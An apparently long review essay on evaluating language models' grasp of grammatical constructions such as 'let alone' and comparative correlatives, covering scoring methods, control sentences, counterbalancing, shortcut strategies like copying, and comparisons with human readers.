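The gap between 4.9% and 94.0% doesn't measure the difference in understanding between the two kinds of model, because the researchers tested them in different ways. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, they told GPT-4.1 that it must understand the "let alone" construction, gave it the sentence, and asked which of two statements was more likely to be true. The small models got no such hint, and their score also depended on the control sentences.

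The testing method alone can make a large difference. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They prompted each model for the answer, and separately turned every option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. As model size increased, accuracy on the statements rose slowly and levelled off, while prompted accuracy rose steeply. As a result, small models often did worse when prompted than on the statements, but large models did much better. Instruction tuning made prompting overtake the statement method at smaller model sizes.

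If "let alone" follows the same pattern, GPT-4.1 would have scored lower if tested on its probabilities instead of with a prompt, and the small models would have done no better with a prompt. In that case, each kind of model was tested with the method more favourable to it. This is reasonable for finding out what each can do, but it makes the two scores a poor basis for estimating how much a model gains from size or training text.

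### Rocks that differ in size

A model may know what "let alone" means and still fail on the coloured crates because it can't connect two colours to any scale. For their 2026 study, Scivetti and colleagues therefore wrote sentences in which the scale is obvious, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." They also covered three related phrases ("much less," "not to mention" and "never mind"), with about 3,500 pairs of examples for each.

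The follow-ups are "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder." A model that ignores "let alone" will still prefer "easier," because huge rocks are harder to lift. This problem is a side effect of using an obvious scale to avoid another one, so the test needs a control to measure how much of the preference comes from plausibility. The control is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one," which doesn't imply that either rock is easier to lift.

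Let $s$ be the surprisal of a follow-up, $T_{+}$ the plausible follow-up and $T_{-}$ the implausible one. The preference for the plausible follow-up after a first sentence containing "let alone" is

$$\Delta(\text{let alone}) = s(T_{-}\mid \text{let alone}) - s(T_{+}\mid \text{let alone}),$$

and $\Delta(\text{or})$ is the same difference after the control sentence. Accuracy over $k$ items is the share in which the construction strengthens the preference:

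$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[\Delta_i(\text{let alone})>\Delta_i(\text{or})\right].$$

Suppose a model gives "harder" a surprisal of 23 and "easier" 20 after "let alone," and 22.5 and 20.5 after "or." Its preference for "easier," the plausible follow-up, is 3 after "let alone" and 2 after "or," so it gets the item right. If both preferences were about 2, they would reflect only the model's information about rocks. Tiny differences would then decide each item, and accuracy would be about 50%.

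A model may still prefer the more common word "easier," or follow-ups that mention the two rocks in their original order. Either preference could affect the result, so Scivetti and colleagues balanced both features.

Changing the control word from "and" to "or" also looks like an improvement, since English speakers rarely use "and" this way after "couldn't". In the 2025 study, models that had never seen "let" or "alone" still scored 62.9% on the rule that "let alone" needs a negative word. The researchers suggest that the control helped these models, because "and" may be slightly unusual in negative sentences. An odd-sounding control sentence can raise or lower a model's score even if the model knows nothing about the construction.

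The score rises with any shift toward the correct follow-up, even if the model still gives the wrong one a higher probability, so it doesn't measure how often a model would interpret the sentence correctly.

### The results for 36 models

The table shows 13 of the 36 models. The last two columns give percent accuracy, averaged over the four phrases, on tests of form like those of 2025 and on the meaning items. Chance is 50%. Ettin models come in masked and autoregressive versions at each size.

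| Model | Parameters | Training text (words and word pieces) | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, masked | 68 million | 2 trillion | 92.9 | 32.0 |
| OPT | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4 | 50.9 |
| Ettin, masked | 150 million | 2 trillion | 94.8 | 78.0 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 160 billion | 87.7 | 66.9 |
| Ettin, masked | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
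| Ettin, masked | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 91.9 | 71.9 |
| Ettin, autoregressive | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 260 billion | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 180 billion | 97.0 | 63.1 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6 | 80.1 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Scivetti and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 400 million parameters. Most smaller models scored at or below chance on meaning, regardless of how much text they were trained on, and most larger ones scored above chance. But the masked Ettin model with 150 million parameters did well, while the Pythia model with 1.4 billion barely beat chance. The masked Ettin model with a billion parameters scored 21 points lower than the one with 400 million. Only three of the 36 models scored above 90%, and all three are in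 the table.

When the researchers entered size, amount of training text and type of model into one regression, only size had a significant effect. The amount of text was significant when they tested it alone, but less so than size.

RoBERTa-large, the strongest model in the 2022 comparative-correlative test, scored 66.9% here. Both sizes of BERT scored just under 50%, and RoBERTa-base scored 52.6%. This is some evidence that RoBERTa-large's 2022 results were not due to luck alone.

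The 2025 models might have failed at least partly because they were small, rather than solely because they were trained on too little text. They had 97 million parameters and the same design as OPT. The OPT model with 125 million parameters was trained on about 1,800 times as much text and was tested on the easier, natural sentences, but it still scored only 50.8% on "let alone" (50.9% over all four phrases). The 2025 study can't distinguish these explanations because both of its models were the same size.

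Scivetti and colleagues report that models trained on human-scale data failed all their meaning tests, which fits the 2025 result. However, the paper's tables contain no scores for those models. Of the models in the tables, those from the BERT family had the least training text, about 3 billion words and word pieces, which is 30 times the amount used in 2025.

### Sentences that contradict common sense

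A model could pass the rock items without having learned which way the scale runs. "Let alone" often occurs in comparisons, so it might make a model rely more on what it has learned about sizes and difficulty. This would strengthen the preference for "easier," and the item would be scored as correct.

Scivetti and colleagues tested for this with reversed sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one." A model that understands the "let alone" construction should move towards the implausible follow-up, while one that only relies more on common sense will move towards the plausible one and fail.

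They tested the three models with the highest scores on both kinds of sentence throughout training. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on the natural and the reversed sentences rose along similar paths, though it ended higher on the natural ones. In the two Ettin models, accuracy on the natural sentences jumped early in training without a matching rise on the reversed ones, where it did not stay above chance until much later. Their early success therefore depended on plausibility, and a test with only natural sentences would have made them appear to understand the construction too soon.

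Results on the reversed sentences could also help explain some of the scores well below 50%. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored between 34.9% and 37.2% on each of the four phrases, which is too consistent to be guessing. Perhaps an unfamiliar phrase weakens the influence of the rest of the sentence, including "tiny" and "huge." The plausible follow-up would then have a smaller advantage after "let alone" than after "or," and the model would fail the natural sentences without having misunderstood anything. If this is right, the same model should score above 50% on the reversed sentences, again without understanding them. Averaging the two accuracies would remove most of the effect, just as averaging S1 and S3 removes a preference for "faster." The published table for all 36 models covers only the natural sentences.

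### Form before meaning

Even the smallest models did well on form. In the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, accuracy on form peaked early in training, while accuracy on meaning rose much later. Gains in meaning were not correlated with gains in form, but they were moderately correlated (0.48) with gains on the physical-relations part of Ivanova and colleagues' test, as one might expect when half the task is knowing about sizes and weights.

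This matters to linguists because Construction Grammar holds that people learn a construction's form and meaning together. If they do, language models trained only on text learn constructions differently from people.

The tests of form may just be easier, however. In the 2025 study, the researchers removed all sentences with "let alone" and three related expressions from the training text, and models trained on the remaining text still scored between 91.9% and 97.6% on the three rules of form. These models must have relied on patterns learned from other sentences, such as which phrases can appear after "It is." Nothing comparable helps with the meaning of "let alone." Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that their two kinds of test draw on different parts of grammar. "Form before meaning" is therefore a fair description of the scores, but it's weaker evidence about the order in which models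 learn the form and meaning of one construction.

### Arbitrary or natural sentences

Arbitrary sentences, such as those about crates, are most useful when a model passes, because the answer can only come from the construction. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the construction, may know it only for things with a familiar order, or may fail because the sentences are too strange.

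Natural sentences, by contrast, let a model use common sense. A model that still fails on the sentences about rocks probably doesn't know the construction, provided that the control is sound. A pass could reflect common sense, so interpreting it depends on the control sentence and the reversed items. Natural sentences also cover a narrower range of meanings. The 2026 set has only four scales, and 112 of its 198 templates are about good and bad things, while two are about bright and dim lights. Scivetti and colleagues note that more scales, or less common ones, could change the results, especially for smaller models.

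It is therefore hard to know how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the sentences. Nobody has published an experiment that runs both sets on the same models with the same scoring. The closest published test is the "let alone" part of Oba and Sugawara's, in which the people's names are as arbitrary as the colours of the crates. Only the largest Pythia models improved much on it. On the natural sentences, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters scored 80.6% for "let alone," and the one with 2.8 billion scored 94.4%. This suggests that a model can handle familiar scales well before it can handle arbitrary ones. But Oba and Sugawara had no control sentences, so the models' other preferences had more influence on the scores in their test.

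### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have long debated a similar problem. Young children often fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold all of it in memory, and succeed on a simpler version. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to language models. A task demand is a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into word problems adds task demands to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

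They compared more and less demanding versions of the same tests on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, models either had to produce an answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the others. In the other, the researchers either asked models a question about sentences (such as which of two was more grammatical) or read their probabilities directly. The more demanding version usually gave lower scores, and the gap was larger for smaller models in three of the four abilities tested. It was also larger early in the training of one model, OLMo 7B. In the Pythia family, however, the gap hardly changed with size on several of the tests.

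The two "let alone" studies read the probabilities of their small models directly, a method that demands little, so any extra demand came from the sentences. Having to invent an arbitrary scale for two crates is an unrelated task demand if the test should measure whether a model connects "let alone" with a scale at all, but it is part of the ability if the test should measure whether a model has the construction in the general form that people have.

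The second view seems better supported for people. On nearly all of Oba and Sugawara's "let alone" items, most native speakers chose the intended answer, though the names give no hint of who is harder to help. But the speakers were often not unanimous, so the inference takes people some effort too. It seems fair to conclude that a model that passes the natural and reversed sentences but fails the arbitrary ones has a real but narrower grasp of the construction.

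Wording and format can also affect how well very small models do on a test. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts tasks from child psychology, such as working out what someone falsely believes, for models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Two such models did poorly overall, but their results on the false-belief tasks varied with the question format, so testing only one format could have suggested either that they had the ability or that they lacked it.

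Testing people on the same sentences gives an estimate of how much of a model's failure is due to the sentences themselves. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilds grammatical minimal pairs with increasingly rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, including pairs from eight types of contrast on which models had got worse as the words became rarer. On those eight types, the speakers chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions when the words were common and 87.7% when they were very rare. The share of pairs on which they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, increasingly because they didn't know a word.

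Across the same range, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but by only 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of the three speakers supported the intended answer. So more than a third of the apparent failure came from items that people also found doubtful. Neither "let alone" study reports how people answer its sentences, so nobody can make the same correction for the 4.9%, or for the reversed sentences, where a person might well assume that the writer had mixed up the two rocks.

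## Shortcuts that counterbalancing does not remove

Counterbalancing works against rules that ignore the passage, such as choosing the last candidate or the more common word. But a rule that uses only part of the passage can still get every balanced item right.

### Copying from the right statement

The copying rule is to find the general statement that contains the comparative in the fact ("stronger") and answer with the other comparative in that statement, ignoring the names. It gives the right answer for S1 to S4, even S3, where that statement pairs "stronger" with "slower." The four extra cells of the fully crossed design don't rule it out, because the conclusion in all eight cells is about the stronger person.

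Changing the adjective in the fact doesn't expose the rule either. If Terry is weaker than John, a model using the rule finds the statement with "weaker" and correctly answers "slower." Reversing the conclusion so that it describes the other person does expose it: "Terry is stronger than John. Therefore, John will be ____ than Terry." The table uses the general statements of S1 throughout.

| Fact | Conclusion | Correct word | Copying rule |
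|---|---|---|---|
| Terry is stronger than John | Terry will be ____ than John | faster | faster |
| Terry is stronger than John | John will be ____ than Terry | slower | faster |
| Terry is weaker than John | Terry will be ____ than John | slower | slower |
| Terry is weaker than John | John will be ____ than Terry | faster | slower |

The rule gets every ordinary conclusion right and every reversed one wrong, so its paired accuracy is zero. Always choosing "faster" or the nearest candidate also scores 50% over these four rows. But a model that has learned from its training text that strong people are fast could fill all four gaps correctly without using the general statements. The tester therefore has to add the S3 swap, which makes eight versions.

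A more elaborate rule passes all eight. It copies the adjective from the fact when the conclusion names the two people in the same order, and otherwise picks the other candidate. Rewording the fact as "Compared with John, Terry is stronger" breaks that rule. Each new version requires a rule closer to what a competent reader does, and eventually the difference no longer matters.

A model that passes the reversed conclusions might still not be using the construction's meaning, because any sentence that puts "stronger" near "faster" could have the same effect. A control could replace the general statements with "Anna likes the stronger ones and the faster ones. Ben likes the weaker ones and the slower ones." Nothing about Terry's speed follows from these sentences. If a model favours "faster" as much after them as after the original ones, it is using the pairing of "stronger" with "faster".

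The 2022 figures contain one hint that RoBERTa-large, the best of the eight models, did more than copy blindly. In S6, the calibration passage whose conclusion is about two people not named in the fact, the fact still contains "stronger," so a model that copied without regard to names would favour "faster" there too. Dividing by S6 would then cancel the copying and leave accuracy near 50%. Weissweiler and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-large scored 65.1%, 62.7% and 65.3% on S1, S2 and S3 after this division, so its preference for the right word was stronger when the fact and the conclusion shared their names. But repeating the names could cause that by itself, whoever is stronger, and only a reversed conclusion would show whether the model kept track of which person was stronger.

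The comparative-correlative items in *CxMP* are also not fully counterbalanced, because the right answer is always the person named first. The two questions only reverse the halves of the general statement ("The stronger you become, the harder you work"), so a model that always picks the first name scores 100% on both questions and zero on both of Oba and Sugawara's bias measures. To fix this, half of the items could say that N1 works less hard than N2. The smaller Pythia models did poorly on these items, so they were evidently not using this rule, but the largest models' better scores could come from either the rule or understanding the sentences.

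### What copying looks like inside a model

Some researchers look for copying in a model's internal computation. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If *a* came before *b* earlier in the text and *a* appears again, the head attends to the earlier *b* and raises its probability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find such heads using a random sequence that is repeated. Copying predicts every item in the second half, so the researchers measure how much attention each head pays to the item that followed the current item's earlier occurrence. At a length of 128, ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads.

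An induction head of this simple kind can't solve the Terry item, because the word after "stronger" in the general statement is "you." The shortcut needs a looser match that skips to the next comparative. RoBERTa, at least, predicts comparatives in these positions. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) hid 99 comparatives in real examples of the construction, and in 98 cases at least 99% of the words RoBERTa rated as likely were comparatives.

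However, models can also use copying to make deductions, so finding a copying head would not settle whether a model takes the shortcut. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) examined models that had learned to solve logic problems. The models used induction heads to look up a word in the prompt and carry it forward, both to complete a rule and to move on to the next one. Over 4,096 new examples, an average of 99.2% of the relevant attention in the first step and 99.8% in the second went to the position of the needed word.

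The model is taking the shortcut if only the word "stronger" determines which place it copies from, and drawing the inference if the choice also depends on who is stronger and whom the conclusion is about. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studies a closely related question with names. Late layers could copy a name from the prompt, but only when they also attended to the words around it. Those words might supply information about the answer or steer attention to the right name, and the experiments try to separate these two effects.

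Interventions give better evidence of what causes a model's mistakes than observation does. Dahiya and Blondin traced a below-chance score to heads that copy a repeated name. To test whether these heads copied the name itself or only registered that some name had occurred before, they replaced only the information a head read at the first mention with information from a prompt that had a different name there. They treat the outcome as their direct causal evidence of copying. They also removed an internal signal from which a simple classifier could detect the repetition, and the below-chance scores got worse. A classifier can therefore find information inside a model that does not cause its mistakes.

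Copying seems easy to trigger in question answering. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added fixed patterns to models' internal states to push them towards copying from the prompt or recalling facts from training. They could induce copying from several places in the input, but restoring recall was less reliable.

All of these experiments used other tasks. For the Terry item, a researcher could swap the internal representations of the two names in the fact and check whether the model's answer changes between "faster" and "slower." A model that only copies would give the same answer.

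### A preference for one answer

Even if a tester matches the words of two sentences perfectly, a model can still succeed by favouring one of the possible answers. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, showed this with sentences such as "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was so happy that I was freed." The happiness caused the crying in the first sentence, but the release caused the happiness in the second. Removing "so" shows the difference, because the second sentence implies "I was happy that I was freed", while the first does not imply "I was happy that I cried."

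They collected 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, including 111 pairs in which the same adjective appears once in each kind of sentence, so the adjective can't give away the answer. Some pairs use adjectives of belief, as in "I was so certain that I saw you," where neither half causes the other. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether each sentence entailed its version without "so." Accuracy was below 10% on sentences like the one about crying and about 90% on the others, because the models nearly always answered "entailment." A test with only the second kind would have made all three models appear to understand the construction very well.

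Scores on the follow-up questions depend a lot on the form of the answer. In the table, "result" sentences are like the one about crying, and "cause" sentences are like the one about being freed. All figures are percentages, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Question | GPT-4, result | GPT-4, cause | GPT-4, average | Llama 2, result | Llama 2, cause | Llama 2, average |
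|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first part cause the second? | 84.0 | 8.9 | 46.4 | 93.7 | 47.0 | 70.3 |
| Did the second part cause the first? | 40.2 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Which of the two is right? | 54.8 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 45.5 | 78.3 | 61.9 |

GPT-4 scored 84% on one class of sentences in the first row because it tended to answer yes. Its average rose by about 20 points when it had to choose between two full statements instead of answering yes or no. Llama 2 scored above 60% on all three questions, so it had picked up something about the direction of causation, even though it failed the main task.

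Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal representations of whole sentences. These classifiers separated the classes slightly better than one that used only the list of words, so the representations contained a little of the distinction that the models' answers missed. Given Dahiya and Blondin's result, however, this doesn't show that the models used it.

Those models are several generations old, but newer models still lean towards one answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested models on practical questions whose answers depend on an unstated condition. Somebody who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away has to drive, because the car must be there. A model can answer "drive" for that reason, or because driving is its usual answer to such questions. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first kind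 of model would answer "walk" and the second would still answer "drive".

They wrote 100 pairs of such scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, and only one of them has the condition. For every version, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the right action. The table shows how often raters and some of the ten models chose the option that the condition calls for. The models were tested as their providers served them in July 2026.

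| | Condition applies (%) | Condition absent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the condition when it applied, which would rank it first in a one-sided test. But it also acted on the condition in 18% of cases where there was none, so it ranked fourth when both versions counted. All ten models scored higher on the one-sided measure than on the paired one. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

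The same tendency can mislead testers who try to fix a model or automate grading. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, its score on the scenarios with a condition barely moved, and it applied absent conditions about five points more often. Only one of twelve such combinations of prompt and model clearly helped. Li, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade answers using a rubric that stated the condition for the whole pair, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the condition no longer applied.

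In seven open models, they also measured how the preference for walking changed as the distance grew. The preference fell along nearly the same curve whether the errand was washing the car or getting coffee, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B usually got the car wash right, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee ten metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make it choose driving.

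### One sentence pattern, two meanings

A model may also learn to attach the most common meaning to a sentence pattern. "He hammered the metal flat" means that the hammering made the metal flat. Linguists call this a resultative. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same sequence of noun phrase, verb, noun phrase and adjective, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. This is a depictive, in which the adjective describes the state the apples were in when I bought them. A model that assumes the verb always causes the state would score well on a test set that contains only resultatives.

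*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations. Its first set has 435 items from eight constructions, built from real sentences that often use unexpected words, such as "I brushed my hair smooth." A template turns each sentence into a statement that follows from it or contradicts it, for example "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat," and the model has to judge how the two are related.

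The second set has 99 items from five constructions that look exactly like five of the first eight but mean something else. For example, "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" comes with two statements. The statement that the scholars were alive before the burial is true. The statement that the burial caused them to become alive would be true only if the sentence were a resultative. A model that always applies the more familiar meaning gets both wrong.

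| | Familiar constructions (%) | Same pattern, different meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |
| Human annotators | 90 | 83 |

In one of its errors, GPT-4o judged that "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" contradicts the sentence about the apples, as it would if that sentence had the resultative meaning. Worked examples from the first set raised GPT-4o's score on that set to 96%, but its score on the second set stayed between 53% and 57%.

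With 99 items, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, so GPT-4o's 30-point drop is far too large to be chance. The 12-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, a model built to reason at length, is weaker evidence, and o1 was tested on only part of the data in some conditions. The human figures need more caution. They measure how often a second annotator, who was one of the researchers, agreed with the original label, and the team had revised the first set until agreement reached 90%. People who didn't know the purpose of the test might do worse on both sets.

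Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues attribute the drop to frequency. The resultative has a very common version with "make," while the depictive works with almost any verb and has no typical example to learn from. This is a reasonable guess, but they could not count either pattern because they had no access to the training text. Newer models may have overcome the problem, but Oba and Sugawara's set can't show whether they have. All of its resultative items, such as "N1 pushed N2 awake," have the familiar cause-and-result meaning, so a model that reads every such pattern that way would pass them.

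### When the sentence gets harder

A shortcut may appear only when a sentence is hard enough. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested sentences with nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and their hardest sentences have six. Half of the 360 sentences describe ordinary events. The other half give each noun the typical actions of another, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Both halves have the same structure, so a model that works from the structure should do equally well on them.

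They asked up to 42 questions about each sentence, 9,720 in all, and tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a reasoning mode. Without reasoning, the models did about equally well on ordinary and odd sentences with one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, they did better on the ordinary sentences, and the gap grew with each level of nesting. The table gives Claude's accuracy in percent on the easiest questions, which ask who did what.

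| Nested clauses | Ordinary | Odd | Ordinary, with reasoning | Odd, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Most tests of meaning use sentences about as complex as the first row, where Claude hardly seems to rely on plausibility. When sentences have six clauses, it gets most questions right if the events are ordinary and fewer than half if they are odd. The simplest explanation is that Claude uses the sentence structure when it can and otherwise relies on what dogs and mailmen usually do.

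Reasoning mode nearly closed this gap but opened a new one on the medium questions, which ask the model to count the people or animals in the sentence or to follow two links in the chain. Claude showed almost no gap on these questions without reasoning, but with it scored 13 points lower on odd sentences at six clauses. The written reasoning sometimes shows why. Gemini declined to name who had read someone their rights, although the sentence said that a teacher did. On simple counting, Claude and DeepSeek found the right number and then rejected it.

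Madhusudan and colleagues' headline figure for Claude, a median gap of 26.8 points across 36 combinations of question level and type, is easy to misread. Claude's average advantage on ordinary sentences, calculated from the published scores by difficulty, is below 8 points, and on the medium and hard questions the difference is usually within 5 points of zero. The median may count the size of each gap regardless of its direction. On questions about the consequences of somebody's involvement, the models did better on the odd sentences (20.4% against 14.8%).

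The odd sentences also use different words, including rare verbs such as "trumpeted at," so the two halves are not minimal pairs. But if rare verbs were the main cause of the gap, it should already have been large at one and two clauses.

### Memorised sentences and reworded ones

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a pronoun test built from twin sentences, shows how hard it is to foresee every shortcut. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis by email that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without progress on understanding. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on one version of the challenge than a program that always gives the most common answer. By May 2019 a system had reached 72.5% on the standard collection, and accuracy reached 90% six months later.

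Some items had flaws that their writers could not easily see. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one a few miles away, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday." The reader has to decide which house "it" refers to. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a 2021 Google search reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house," so a program can answer correctly from phrase frequency alone. Pairing the sentences does not remove this shortcut, because the phrase contains the word that changes between the twins.

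They also cite Elazar and colleagues' explanations for the apparent success, which include lenient scoring, clues in the wording, and the possibility that the training text contained the sentences or the knowledge needed to solve them.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested this last explanation on the larger Winogrande collection. They took its 1,267 validation sentences, discarded 82 faulty ones, and had five language models rewrite the rest so that the gap came last. They checked the results by hand and corrected 433. A model that understands the original sentence should also understand the new one, but every model tested did worse on the rewritten sentences. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, from 66% to 56% for the largest Gemma 2, and from 69% to 58% for the largest OPT.

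Memorisation explained little of this. The training text of the Pythia models contained none of the original sentences, yet the larger Pythia models still had a gap of about ten points. The collection that Gevers and colleagues checked for LLaMA 1 contained 22 of the sentences. The models did not do significantly better on those, but with so few sentences the test could have detected only a very large effect.

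The drop may not come from the wording either, because the scoring changed too. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues compared the probability of the words after the gap, which are the same for both candidates. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the gap, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. This favors common or short candidates, a vocabulary bias that the first method mostly avoids. The researchers regard the new scoring as the better measure of understanding, but a lower score under it doesn't show that the models had relied on clues in the old wording.

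They also rewrote 100 sentences from the original Winograd collection, much of which is in common training text, and 100 from Winogrande's test set, whose answers are private. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy fell by about 9 points on the Winogrande sample and about 24 on the Winograd sample. The change of scoring affected both samples, so comparing the two drops removes much of its effect. The 15-point difference suggests that memory or clues in the exact wording helped considerably with the Winograd sentences. None of these models is recent, and the researchers note that newer ones may have been trained on the test sentences.

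### People take shortcuts too

Defenders of language models can reply that people also settle for approximate meanings, which psychologists who study reading call "good enough" processing. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people at first, although the comparison makes no sense. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a reasoning model wrote chains of reasoning that were roughly 800 to 1,900 tokens longer for such sentences than for matched normal ones.

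Pronouns mislead people as well. In "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence," readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the council makes more sense. Kocijan and colleagues report that even Davis misread a newspaper sentence about a novelist who found old letters to "his" great-great-grandmother. Davis took "his" to mean the letters' nineteenth-century author, and realised only later in the article that the author could hardly have written to an ancestor that distant.

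This reply is right that a model that sometimes uses a shortcut may still understand the sentence, just as a careless reader does, and that a few errors on odd sentences are poor evidence against understanding. But the reply does not apply to a test that a shortcut can pass. If copying is enough to solve all the Terry items, a perfect score does not show whether a person or a model understood the general statement.

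The human data also suggest that people rely on these shortcuts less than most models do. Annotators lost 7 points when a familiar pattern had an unfamiliar meaning, while GPT-4o lost 30. In the tests of practical advice, one model in ten was as selective as the human raters. With nested sentences, people did better on the ordinary version at two and four clauses but on the odd version at three. That comparison is weak because it used only eight sentences, with three people answering six questions about each.

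Weissweiler and colleagues report no human scores for their items. People would presumably find "Therefore, John will be ____ than Terry" harder than the ordinary conclusion, since they have to reverse the comparison, and some would get it wrong. Without human error rates on both versions, a tester can't tell how large a gap between a model's scores on the two should count against it.
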